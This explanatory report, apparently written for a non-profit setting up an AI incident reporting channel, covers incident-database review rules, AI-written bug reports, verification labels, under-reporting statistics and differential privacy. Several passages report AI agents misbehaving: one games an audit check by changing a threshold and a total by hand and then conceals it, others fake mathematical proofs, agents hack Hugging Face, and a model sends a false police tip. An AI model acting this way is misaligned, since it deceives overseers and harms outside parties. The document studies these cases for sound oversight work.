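The AI Incident Database has the most detailed public rules for reviewing AI reports. Its editors don't investigate events themselves. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database records publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether each one is true. The editors use "report" to mean a source, such as a news article or court filing, and "incident" to mean their own short account of the event.

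An editor first enters the source and then asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the source identify an AI system, even if not the exact model?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm, so that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

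The fourth question excludes many complaints. A chatbot outage is not an incident, even if thousands of people report it, unless it had a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care. A model error that stays inside a test or a private draft does not normally qualify either.

Before creating an incident, the editor searches for the event by names, places and distinctive phrases. The editor adds later articles or lawsuits about the same event to the existing entry. A separate event becomes a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If unsure, the editor should keep the source and ask for editorial review. These rules matter because many reports cover the same event. By 10 March 2025 the database held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with 1 to 58 reports on each, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Most submitters had sent only one report,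 while a handful had sent hundreds.

Material that fails the test can still be worth keeping. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that two years after the database's public launch, its review queue had filled with "issues" that did not qualify as incidents. Editors now have a separate category for issues, which are possible harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) found that most full reports in the queue were one to two weeks old, but many bare links, sent in without a completed form, had been there for one to two years. Editors may have had good reason to put the links last, but a supplier's logs would have disappeared long before anyone opened the links.

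When later reporting undermines a claim, the editors revise the entry, reclassify it or remove it from the incident collection. They may use AI tools, but they must open every source and check that it attributes the event to AI. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors about confirmation bias, such as accepting a weak allegation because it fits what they already think of a company. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) raises a similar concern about manual review in general and recommends regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification. The non-profit could do this on a small scale by having each reviewer decide 20 of the other's cases a month without seeing the original decision.

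Most of this procedure would suit the non-profit, but the fifth question would not, because the nurse's report has no public source. The database accepts a first-hand social-media post as a last resort if editors can preserve or corroborate it, but the nurse has posted nothing. So the non-profit has to do the checking that the database leaves to journalists, courts and regulators.

### curl and AI-written bug reports

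curl used to pay people who found security flaws in it. During 2025 the project received a growing number of plausible but worthless reports written with AI, which its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, calls "AI slop". LWN, a news site about free software, describes his attempts to stop them. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked better, though not well enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

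The curl project also moved its reporting to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and returned to HackerOne, its previous platform, a month later. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that GitHub could not publish rejected reports marked as invalid, label reports for statistics or give the security team a place for private comments. The project wanted to publish every report after handling it, including the wrong ones. It also wanted to ban abusive users and set conditions for submitting, such as a minimum account age. An anonymous channel can use labels and private comments, but it has no accounts to ban.

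By April 2026 the slop had gone. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reports that about 15 to 16 per cent of submissions were confirmed vulnerabilities, the same rate as before the slop or slightly higher, and that many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Almost every reporter still used AI. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from ending the payments, because AI tools got better at finding flaws over the same months.

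However, the workload got worse. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and they included very detailed duplicates. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg described getting more than one long, credible report a day and said his wife had become concerned about his working hours. From 1 July to 3 August, the project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts.

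Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and to use the private channel only for those of high or critical severity. More than 90 per cent of submissions over the past few years had fallen below high severity, so outsiders can now help assess most of them. Attackers have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but the project accepts this because those flaws do limited damage.

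The non-profit can't copy this policy directly, since the nurse's report might identify her. But it should also expect better tools to bring fewer bad reports but more good ones than it can handle. In the base-rate example, 5 per cent of reports were real and new. If that rose to 15 per cent, the same filter would pass 220 reports, 135 of them real, and the reviewers would have 69 minutes for each after a quick look at all 1,000. They would also have three times as many real failures to discuss with suppliers, and a spam filter would not reduce that work.

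### Palisade's misalignment bounty

From 5 August to 9 September 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit, offered money for examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users had not intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine, or 3 per cent. One award was $1,000, three were $500 and five were $250, for a total of $3,750.

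Palisade solved the problem of reproducing reports by requiring each contributor to supply a prompt, a description and a container, which is a sealed software environment that runs the same way on any computer. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each container, used a language model to search the logs for genuine misbehaviour, and then had people examine every example. Security researchers can meet a requirement like this, but the nurse can't put her hospital's scheduling system in a container.

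The 3 per cent does not measure how many submissions were true, because the judges also wanted cases that were new, easy to explain and likely to spread widely. They could reject a real failure for being dull. A reporting channel should welcome dull reports, even when many people have already reported the same fault.

The winning entries also show how hard it is to define a staged failure. In one, the agent had to audit some transactions and pass an automatic check, but the audit failed the check because it flagged too few anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000. When a faulty script still reported no anomalies, the agent changed the total to 5 by hand. It later declined to say how it had done the task. The contributor had built a check that rewarded finding more anomalies, but nobody had told the agent to change the definition or conceal what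 it had done.

Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that contributors could refine their entries until the agent misbehaved, which is different from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. They marked suggestive wording in the winning prompts but did not test what happened without it. A reviewer can rerun such a case without the suggestive phrases. If the behaviour disappears, the report is still useful but concerns a narrower flaw.

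### Reports from AI agents

In January 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposed that agents as well as people should be able to report incidents. Two hotlines for this purpose opened in September 2026, as Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, created one of them, the AI Contact Hotline. The other, the AI Agent Hotline, lets agents file a report from a command line, without a browser or email account, and mark it for publication. People can also use both, according to Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien*.

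By the middle of that month, agents had made three reports, according to the Austrian newspaper Heute. Two were about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, which was already public, and the third was about an incident that was not. The AI Agent Hotline also offers developers text to paste into their agents' instructions, which tells the agents to report credible signs of unauthorised access or misuse of login details. Reviewers need to know what instructions an agent had, because one told to look for misconduct may report more false alarms.

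Evidence on whether agents will report one another is mixed. In one case, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 hard mathematical problems and told them to obey the rules or risk losing their reward. One agent found a way to submit a solution without solving the problem, and others copied it until the group had "solved" 34 of them. Then one agent publicly denounced the cheating. Agents who objected audited the false proofs, warned the others and organised a boycott, and eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14, according to Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen*. When their complaints got no response, they used the platform's bug-reporting tool to alert the human organisers.

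In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, METR and Greenblatt found that only five or six of the thousands of agents had considered raising the alarm, and none did. The DeepMind agents had an explicit rule, a reward at stake and a bug-report tool, any of which might explain the difference. The DeepMind experiment still suggests that an operator should read reports sent through related channels, such as bug reports, since an agent with something to report may use the nearest form it can find.

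Agents may be even less likely to report themselves. *Xodarap's Shortform* describes a programme that offers AI models cash to report their own misalignment. In one round only Gemini 2.5 Flash did so, and it asked for the money to go to MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Neither its confession nor the other models' denials should count as strong evidence, because a model can produce either without any knowledge of its own faults.

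AI agents can also file reports that nobody wanted. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and Fortune described the tip in its coverage that month. The tip was marked as spam, so screening caught it, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report what had happened, which the police called "unacceptable".

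A false report from an agent is itself an AI failure worth recording, so the non-profit should count such reports and tell the agent's developer about them. It should treat any agent's report as a lead to check, and ask for the log and the name of whoever is responsible for the agent. An agent being tested may also report, in good faith, a company or break-in that was invented for the test. But a report that sounds like a hoax may be true. If someone had reported in July that an AI model was sending murder tips to the police, a reviewer might well have dismissed it.

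Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, told the outlet that there are many grey areas, and warned against moving towards automated surveillance in which people fear that a remark to an AI will bring the police. The non-profit can reduce this risk by accepting agents' reports only if they are about AI systems, and rejecting any that accuse a user.

### Labels and defamation

The non-profit will never be able to verify most of its reports, so anything it publishes about a single case needs a label. "Unverified" is honest but vague, because it could mean that the reviewers tried to reproduce the failure 150 times or that they never looked. A label should therefore name the check:

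- one report, no checks;
- several apparently independent reports;
- reproduced by the non-profit;
- confirmed by the supplier;
- disputed by the supplier.

Every case needs a label, since readers may assume that an unlabeled case is true. The OECD's incident monitor partly does this. Its entry *AI Chatbots Posing as Humans Frustrate Consumers* (2024), for example, has a note marking the summary as AI-generated, a disclaimer separating it from the OECD's official views, and a paragraph explaining why the event is classified as an incident or hazard.

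A label doesn't remove the risk of a lawsuit for defamation, which generally means publishing a false statement of fact that damages the reputation of a person or company. English courts generally treat someone who repeats an allegation as if they had made it, so adding "allegedly" is not enough. A company suing there must, however, show serious financial loss. In the United States, Section 230 protects websites from most claims over what their users write, but not over what their own staff write, so it might cover the nurse's words but not a reviewer's summary of them. Even a weak claim could cost a two-person organisation more than it can afford, so the non-profit should have its lawyer read any account that names a company.

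Careful wording reduces the danger. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use words such as "reportedly" for allegations, but to state an event as fact if the company has admitted it or a court has found it proved. They identify victims mainly by group, such as "elderly scam victims", and name a person only if the name matters to the story. Under these rules, the non-profit could write that a hospital employee reported that a scheduling agent deleted a rota and then denied doing so. It should not write that the agent lied or that the supplier sold a dangerous product, because it can prove neither.

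Truth is usually a defence, but the operator may have to prove it, and by the fourth month the non-profit has deleted most of its evidence. Keeping the evidence longer would protect the non-profit but put the nurse at greater risk. A better rule is to publish an individual account that names a product only if the non-profit has reproduced the failure or the supplier has confirmed it, because the evidence then no longer depends on the nurse. The non-profit can keep other cases on file, and a report from another hospital may later support them.

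## Computing and releasing totals

The non-profit can include cases in its totals even when it can't publish them individually. One such total is the thirty rotas deleted after one update. Before publishing that figure, the non-profit has to work out what it means and make sure nobody can use it to identify a reporter.

### Why a count of reports is not a count of failures

The number of reports about a system is roughly the product of three quantities: how many people use it, how often it fails each of them, and how likely they are to report a failure. The operator sees only the result. In this invented comparison, system A has 300 reports and system B has 60:

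| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 300 | 60 |
| Users | 30 million | 2 million |
| Reports per million users | 10 | 30 |
| Failures that users report | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Failures per million users | 10,000 | 6,000 |

A has five times as many reports as B, but B has three times as many per user. If B's users are five times as likely to report a failure, A's failure rate per user is about 1.7 times B's. An operator would not know the figures in the fourth row, but only their ratio affects the comparison, and A is worse whenever B's users are more than three times as likely to report a failure. That could easily happen if B is a coding tool for professionals and A is a chatbot that people use on their phones.

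A hidden factor could also make people more likely both to use B and to report. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests checking for this with the E-value, which for an observed ratio *R* is *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1)). If the ratio is three, a factor such as professional use would have to raise both probabilities about 5.4-fold to explain the whole gap.

The number of users may be the wrong denominator, since one person may ask a chatbot a question a month while another runs an agent all day. Self-driving cars have a better denominator in miles driven, which companies testing them in California must report along with every collision. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news coverage. From January 2019 to February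 2025, the two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 means they rose and fell together and 0 means they had no linear relationship. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the number per million miles seemed to fall, though the decline could easily be chance.

Counts can also greatly exaggerate a trend. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) studied how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when Americans sought support. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's figures and estimates of chatbot use, they estimated that about 2.4 million conversations went badly in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They also estimated that the total number of conversations seeking such support tripled, from about 4 million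 to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60 to 33 per cent. These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59 per cent probability that use had risen while the failure rate had fallen.

They also searched the OECD's incident monitor, where duplicates were a bigger problem. It had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles on the topic, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

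Some failures are rarely reported. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for AI misbehaviour in posts on X, notes that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts, and that less technical users may not realise they have seen anything unusual. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a distinct event to report.

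Publicity changes how many people report from one month to the next. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that attention to AI will increase the number of recorded incidents, but warns that failures may get less coverage as they become routine. A television item about the scheduling agent could triple the non-profit's reports in a week even if failures were no more frequent. The form asks when each failure happened. If most of the new reports describe failures from before the broadcast, publicity probably explains the increase.

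Recent months tend to look better than they were, because some reports have yet to arrive. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving-car incidents. Epidemiologists correct for such delays with *nowcasting*, which uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. If 60 per cent of the reports about a month's failures have usually arrived by the time the non-profit publishes, it can estimate from a count of 30 that the eventual total will be about 50.

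### Estimating how much goes unreported

Dai and colleagues' framework for aggregated individual reporting gives operators three ways to handle differences in reporting. They can take the reports as they are, assume that the differences are not too extreme, or look for other evidence, for example by verifying some of the reports. Researchers studying city complaint lines have developed two methods that measure the differences.

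One method estimates reporting rates from duplicate reports. Once someone reports a fallen tree, the city knows the tree is there, and any later reports show how readily people in that area report a tree they can see. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, counted the reports made between the first one and the city's inspection, up to a maximum period. Dividing this count by the length of time it covers gives a reporting rate, without any outside record of fallen trees.

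The same calculation could work for a chatbot that many town councils put on their websites. In a hypothetical example, ten wrong answers in one group of towns receive 5 further reports over a combined 50 days, or 0.1 a day, while ten in another group receive 20 over the same combined period, or 0.4 a day. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one report in *t* days is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*). A wrong answer that stays up for a week therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being reported in the first group and a 94 per cent chance in the second. For every ten reported errors, the estimated total would be about 20 in the first group and 11 in the second.

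Liu and colleagues applied their method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster.

The method needs several independent witnesses, so it suits a public chatbot better than the nurse's rota, because few people saw the rota and they could all discuss it with each other. Liu and colleagues also used anonymised caller details to remove repeat reports from the same person, which an anonymous channel can't reliably do.

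The other method compares reports with inspections that nobody requested. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million complaints in New York with about a million inspections of places such as streets, parks and restaurants, leaving out those prompted by complaints. On the real data, predictions from both sources correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspection results as predictions from complaints alone.

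The non-profit could do the equivalent by contacting a random sample of hospitals that use the agent. If 10 out of 50 had lost a rota and 2 of those 10 had reported it, the reporting rate would be 20 per cent, and 30 reports would imply 150 lost rotas. But with so few cases, the true rate could be from about 3 to 56 per cent, so the number of lost rotas could be as low as 54 or above 1,000. The survey's direct result, that about a fifth of hospitals had lost a rota (with a plausible range of 10 to 34 per cent), would be more useful. To draw the sample, the non-profit would need the supplier's customer list.

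### Testing whether one group sends too many reports

An operator that can't measure reporting rates can state an assumption about them and work out what follows from it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to find groups that a system harms more than others. Its test is *sequential*, meaning the operator updates it as each report arrives.

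The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. For example, if small hospitals are 10 per cent of the scheduling agent's customers but send half the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of five. The operator first chooses a factor, β. The test then checks whether there is enough evidence to reject the *null hypothesis* that the group's share of reports is no more than β times its share of users.

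A group could be over-represented because it suffers more failures or because it reports them more readily, so the test needs an assumption about reporting. Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the rate of reports divided by the rate of harm, and assume that the group's ratio is at most *b* times the average. If the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, its true risk must be at least β/*b* times the average. If β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The reports alone can't show whether the chosen *b* is right.

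Checking the figures after every report and testing many groups both raise the chance of a false alarm. The version of the test that Dai and colleagues found most useful controls false alarms from both sources by treating the evidence as a series of bets.

A hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets that each report will come from a small hospital. Under the null hypothesis with β = 2, at most 20 per cent of reports come from small hospitals. At fair odds for that share, one possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 when a report comes from a small hospital and by 0.8 when it doesn't. If the true share is exactly 20 per cent, the money stays the same on average, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.

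In a game that is fair or worse for the gambler, the chance of ever reaching £50 is at most 1 in 50. The non-profit could run the test separately for five types of hospital and raise an alarm for any type whose money reaches £50. The chance of any false alarm would be at most 5 in 50, or 10 per cent, however long the tests ran. Dividing the permitted error among the groups in this way is called a *Bonferroni correction*. If small hospitals really sent half the reports, the money would typically pass £50 after about 22 reports. The actual test also adjusts the size of the bets as evidence comes in.

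Dai and colleagues tried their betting test on VAERS, the American vaccine database, using reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and set β at 2 and the limit on false alarms at 10 per cent. With the reports in their original order, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. The conditions were favourable, though, because Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for and had official vaccination figures for the denominators.

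In a second, harder test, Dai and colleagues used real decisions on American mortgage applications from 2019, but they had to simulate the reports. Among 115 groups, they looked for those whose members were refused loans unusually often despite having healthy finances. They tried three patterns of reporting, including one in which applicants with the worst finances reported most. With β = 1.2, the betting test took an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag a group, depending on the pattern. With β = 1.8, it took 4,629 to 16,425. The groups it flagged first had, on average, 1.65 to 1.98 times the typical risk. In one simulation, the first group flagged by a faster test with only approximate error control averaged only 1.05 times the typical risk.

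The non-profit could therefore detect a large disparity with a few dozen reports, but would probably never receive enough to detect a small one. It would also have to ask the supplier what share of its customers are small hospitals. The test should use only reports that have passed screening, since many false reports from one group would make it signal a disparity that doesn't exist.

### How a total can expose one report

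Operators often protect the people behind published counts with *small-cell suppression*, withholding any count below a threshold, such as 10. This hides a lone report, but it doesn't always hide that a count has changed by one.

Suppose the non-profit's website shows a running total of reports about the scheduling agent for each sector. The hospital count is 11 on Tuesday evening and 12 on Wednesday morning. Both numbers are above the threshold, so the site displays both. But subtracting them shows that one report came in overnight, and the rule was supposed to hide counts that small. The nurse's manager, who knows that a rota disappeared on Tuesday, can guess what the report was about and who sent it.

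*Differencing* means subtracting published figures to recover a hidden one, and it works even within a single table. If the table gives a total of 46, with 12 reports from hospitals, 30 from schools and a blank for care homes, the missing figure must be 4. The usual remedy is to hide a second figure, but readers may be able to recover both from another table.

Publishing once a month would stop the manager from linking the twelfth report to Tuesday. Leaving old figures unrevised would also help, because a drop from 12 to 11 shows that someone has withdrawn a report. But neither measure works against someone who already knows about the other reports. For example, if the nurse let the non-profit keep her report but not forward it, the supplier would have received only 11 reports. It would know from a published count of 12 that there was another one, and might be able to work out from its logs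 whose it was.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* protects people even from someone who knows every other record. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023, a draft that NIST finalised in March 2025) describes it as a promise that the published result will be about the same whether or not a person contributes their data. Formally, for any two sets of reports that differ by one person's data, the probability of publishing any given result from one set must be at most e^ε times the probability of publishing it from the other. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection.

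The *Laplace mechanism* achieves this for a count by adding random noise. The noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, and large values are much rarer than small ones. Its spread depends on the scale, which is the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. The chance that the noise falls within *t* of zero is 1 − e^(−*t*/scale). If each person can send one report and ε is 1, the scale is 1. The chance is then 95 per cent when *t* is ln 20, or about 3, so the noise changes the count by no more than three reports about 95 per cent of the time.

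A true count of 4 would then usually appear as 1 to 7, so the published figure would be almost useless. A count of 400 would usually appear as 397 to 403, an error of less than 1 per cent. The count of the non-profit's 30 deleted rotas would usually appear as 27 to 33, so the pattern would still be visible.

Noise also limits what someone can learn about the nurse. Suppose the supplier knows about the other 11 reports and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a twelfth. With ε = 1, a published count can raise or lower the odds of a twelfth report by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so the supplier's estimate can rise to at most 73 per cent. With ε = 8, it could rise as high as 99.97 per cent. Values that high are in use. Ted, a blogger on privacy, lists Apple features with values from 2 to 16 per user per day.

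### Several reports, several tables

According to NIST's *Counting Queries*, one person can change a count by at most 1, but this is true only if each person contributes one record. *Differential privacy in practice (easy version)* gives the example of a customer who sends five complaints in a day, which requires five times as much noise. For the non-profit, allowing three reports per person would widen the 95 per cent range from ±3 to ±9. The operator must also enforce the limit by leaving each person's extra reports out of the total.

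An anonymous channel can't do this, and if the noise is set for one report, anyone who sends more gets weaker protection. For someone who sends three, ε is effectively 3 instead of 1, and the supplier's estimate in the example could rise from 50 to 95 per cent. The non-profit should tell reporters this.

Publishing more figures also requires more noise. In a table by product, each report appears in one row, so every row can have noise with a scale of 1. But if the non-profit publishes separate tables by product, sector, region and type of failure, each report affects all four. If it gave each table an ε of 0.25 to keep the total at 1, the 95 per cent range would be 12 either way. A running total has a similar problem, because the same report counts again in every later release. Publishing only each month's new reports avoids this.

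Several other mistakes can weaken the protection or distort the figures:

- If the website generates new noise each time someone loads the page, a visitor can load it 1,000 times and take the average, which will usually be within 0.1 of the true count. The non-profit should generate the noise once and save the result.
- If a category appears only after someone has reported a failure of that kind, its appearance reveals the report. The non-profit should choose the categories in advance and include those with no reports.
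- Hiding small numbers is safe if the rule uses the noisy count, but a rule that uses the true count reveals whether it was above the threshold.
- Noise can make a count negative. Replacing negative numbers with zero is safe for privacy, but it adds about half a report on average to each category whose true count is zero. Forty empty categories would appear to contain about 20 reports between them.

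Noisy totals don't protect anyone if the non-profit also publishes a line of data for every report, since anyone could count the lines. It should therefore release the line-by-line data only to approved researchers and give the public only the totals. Near and Darais warn that differential privacy does not protect the stored reports. They also recommend using existing software because the calculations are easy to get wrong. IBM's Diffprivlib is free and runs on an ordinary computer.

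### A release template

A release should begin by stating exactly what it counts. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count, and over what period. For the rotas, the question could be "Among hospitals that ask the scheduling agent to change a rota, how many rotas does it delete per month?" The non-profit would like to answer this question, and the release has to explain how far its reports fall short.

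*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly disclosed agent failures, is a good model for explaining those limits. It states that its counts depend on who publishes, that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible, and that none of its figures estimates how common failures are or how risky a company is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built from news coverage over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world.

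The template below contains invented figures for one month. It has two sets of counts, one of reports by decision and one of events by product and failure. Each set has an ε of 0.5, for a total ε of 1.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | Reports received from 1 to 31 May; published on 30 June; not revised later |
| What counts | Events in which a hospital's scheduling agent deleted a rota without being asked to |
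| Counting rules | Several reports of one event count once; staged failures appear separately |
| Accepted reports | 203: 13 reproduced, 37 confirmed by the supplier, 153 unverified |
| Other reports | 798: 88 duplicates, 149 with too little information, 243 outside the channel's scope, 12 contradicted by logs, 306 spam or abuse |
| Deleted rotas | 32 events |
| Number of users | Not disclosed by the supplier, so no failure rate |
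| Noise | 95 per cent of individual counts are within 6 of the true number; full protection only for people who sent one report |
| Known biases | Form available only in English; staff who fear reprisals may not report; television coverage on 12 May |
| Changes since last month | Two optional questions removed from the form on 3 May |
| What the figures cannot show | How often the agent fails; whether it is worse than its competitors; whether failures are increasing; whether a product with no reports is safe |

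## What publishing the results does

Once the non-profit publishes its count of 32 deleted rotas, the supplier will read it, as will hospital managers choosing software and nurses who have lost rotas. The supplier may fix the agent in response. The count may also mislead managers about how often the agent fails, and it will probably change how many nurses file a report the following month.

### Products that developers changed

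In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a ChatGPT update unusually quickly after public complaints about the model's flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

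It is hard to tell how much of this the public complaints caused. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says the withdrawal followed widespread reports, while OpenAI mentions "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". Publicity probably had more influence on what the company disclosed. OpenAI had released the update without drawing attention to it, but by 2 May it had published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised changes to training and conceded that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. In the second, it admitted that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because the small group of users who tried it appeared to like it. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to hold back a model over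 faults in its behaviour.

One company's reaction over one weekend is weak evidence of what publicity does in general. The Gender Shades audits of face-analysis software are more informative because the second audit included companies that the first had not named. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three commercial products that classified a person's sex from a photograph. All three were right about lighter-skinned men more than 99 per cent of the time but did far worse on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test that August and added products from two more companies. The table gives the percentage of darker-skinned women that each product misclassified.

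| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The pattern suggests that naming a company makes a difference. But the first audit didn't include Amazon or Kairos, so they may also have improved. Both audits used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its software to pictures of that kind. Amazon disputed its result, arguing among other things that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a face.

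Mozilla's RegretsReporter, the browser extension for YouTube users, got a public reply but no confirmed correction. Mozilla reported in 2021 that YouTube had recommended 71 per cent of the videos that volunteers regretted watching. YouTube answered that it had made more than 30 changes over the past year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that borderline content accounted for well under 1 per cent of what people watched through recommendations. Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of regretted videos and the second is a share of viewing that came through recommendations. An operator that publishes a percentage should expect the company to reply with a different one, so the release needs to state what its percentage is a share of.

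Fairfare's figures were more useful to legislators than to the companies they described. Working with a union of rideshare drivers in Colorado, its developers collected data on more than 76,000 trips by only 45 drivers over 18 months and estimated how much of each fare the platform kept. By the union organisers' own account, the estimates helped to shape and pass a 2024 state law requiring platforms to disclose more, though the organisers had other arguments too. Dai and colleagues point out that both Fairfare and RegretsReporter confirmed what many drivers and viewers already suspected. The totals mattered because a company could no longer dismiss each complaint as a one-off.

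### Publishing complaints about American banks

The best evidence on publication comes from mortgage complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) began publishing individual mortgage complaints on 28 March 2013. Each entry listed the bank, the product, the date, the consumer's postcode and the bank's type of response. The CFPB did not add consumers' own descriptions of what happened until June 2015.

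Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, studied 29 million mortgage applications to 118 large banks from 2011 to 2015. Bad banks might have lost customers even if complaints about them had not been published, so the study used differences within each bank, which could have many complaints in some counties and few in others. In Illinois, for example, Wells Fargo had many complaints in both McHenry and Kendall counties, while Bank of America had many only in McHenry.

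Suppose, using invented figures, that after publication applications to Bank of America fell by 12 per cent in McHenry and 2 per cent in Kendall, a difference of 10 points. If applications to Wells Fargo fell by 5 per cent in McHenry and 4 per cent in Kendall, one of those 10 points probably reflects something about McHenry itself. The remaining nine are the estimated effect of publishing the complaints. Economists call this method a triple difference because it compares applications over time, between banks and between counties.

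An increase of one standard deviation in a bank's published complaint rate in a county was associated with 10.5 per cent fewer mortgage applications to that bank there. The drop first appeared in 2014, the year after publication. Lending to small businesses, which mortgage complaints should not affect, showed no similar change. Total mortgage applications did not fall detectably in counties with more complaints, so borrowers seem to have moved from one bank to another.

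The banks' behaviour may also have changed, though less. Before publication, when a bank's complaint rate in a county was above average, about 44 per cent of the excess remained a month later. After publication, about 37 per cent did. The change was concentrated among banks with many complaints. The effect on applications faded in 2016 and 2017. Dou and Roh think this is consistent with banks having improved, but consumers may also have stopped paying attention. Banks could also have improved their mortgage service by neglecting products that the database did not cover.

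The later release of consumers' own accounts may have had a separate effect. *Does the Disclosure of Consumer Complaints Reduce Racial Disparities* (Li, 2024), a working paper, compares banks just large enough to appear in the database with smaller, exempt banks. Before the release, minority borrowers paid 0.027 percentage points more interest than white borrowers with similar credit risk, or about $54 a year on a $200,000 loan. The release was associated with a 0.0255-point drop in this gap, which nearly closed it. Minority applicants had also been 7.7 percentage points more likely to be refused a loan, and that gap shrank by 1.6 points.

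These results apply to AI only where customers can find out which suppliers drew complaints and can switch to another. Dou and Roh found larger effects in counties with more competition between lenders. A nurse cannot choose her hospital's scheduling agent, but the hospital's managers can if another supplier offers one. Lenders must report their loans, and the personal-finance site NerdWallet used those reports to rate lenders by complaints per loan. Counts of AI reports often lack a good denominator like this.

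### The end of the published accounts

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints and the charts that went with them. In its statement, the bureau argues that the accounts are one-sided and unverified, that people expect a government agency's information to be authoritative, and that publishing the accounts harmed companies needlessly. National Law Review's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) adds that complaints naming the wrong company were not an isolated problem.

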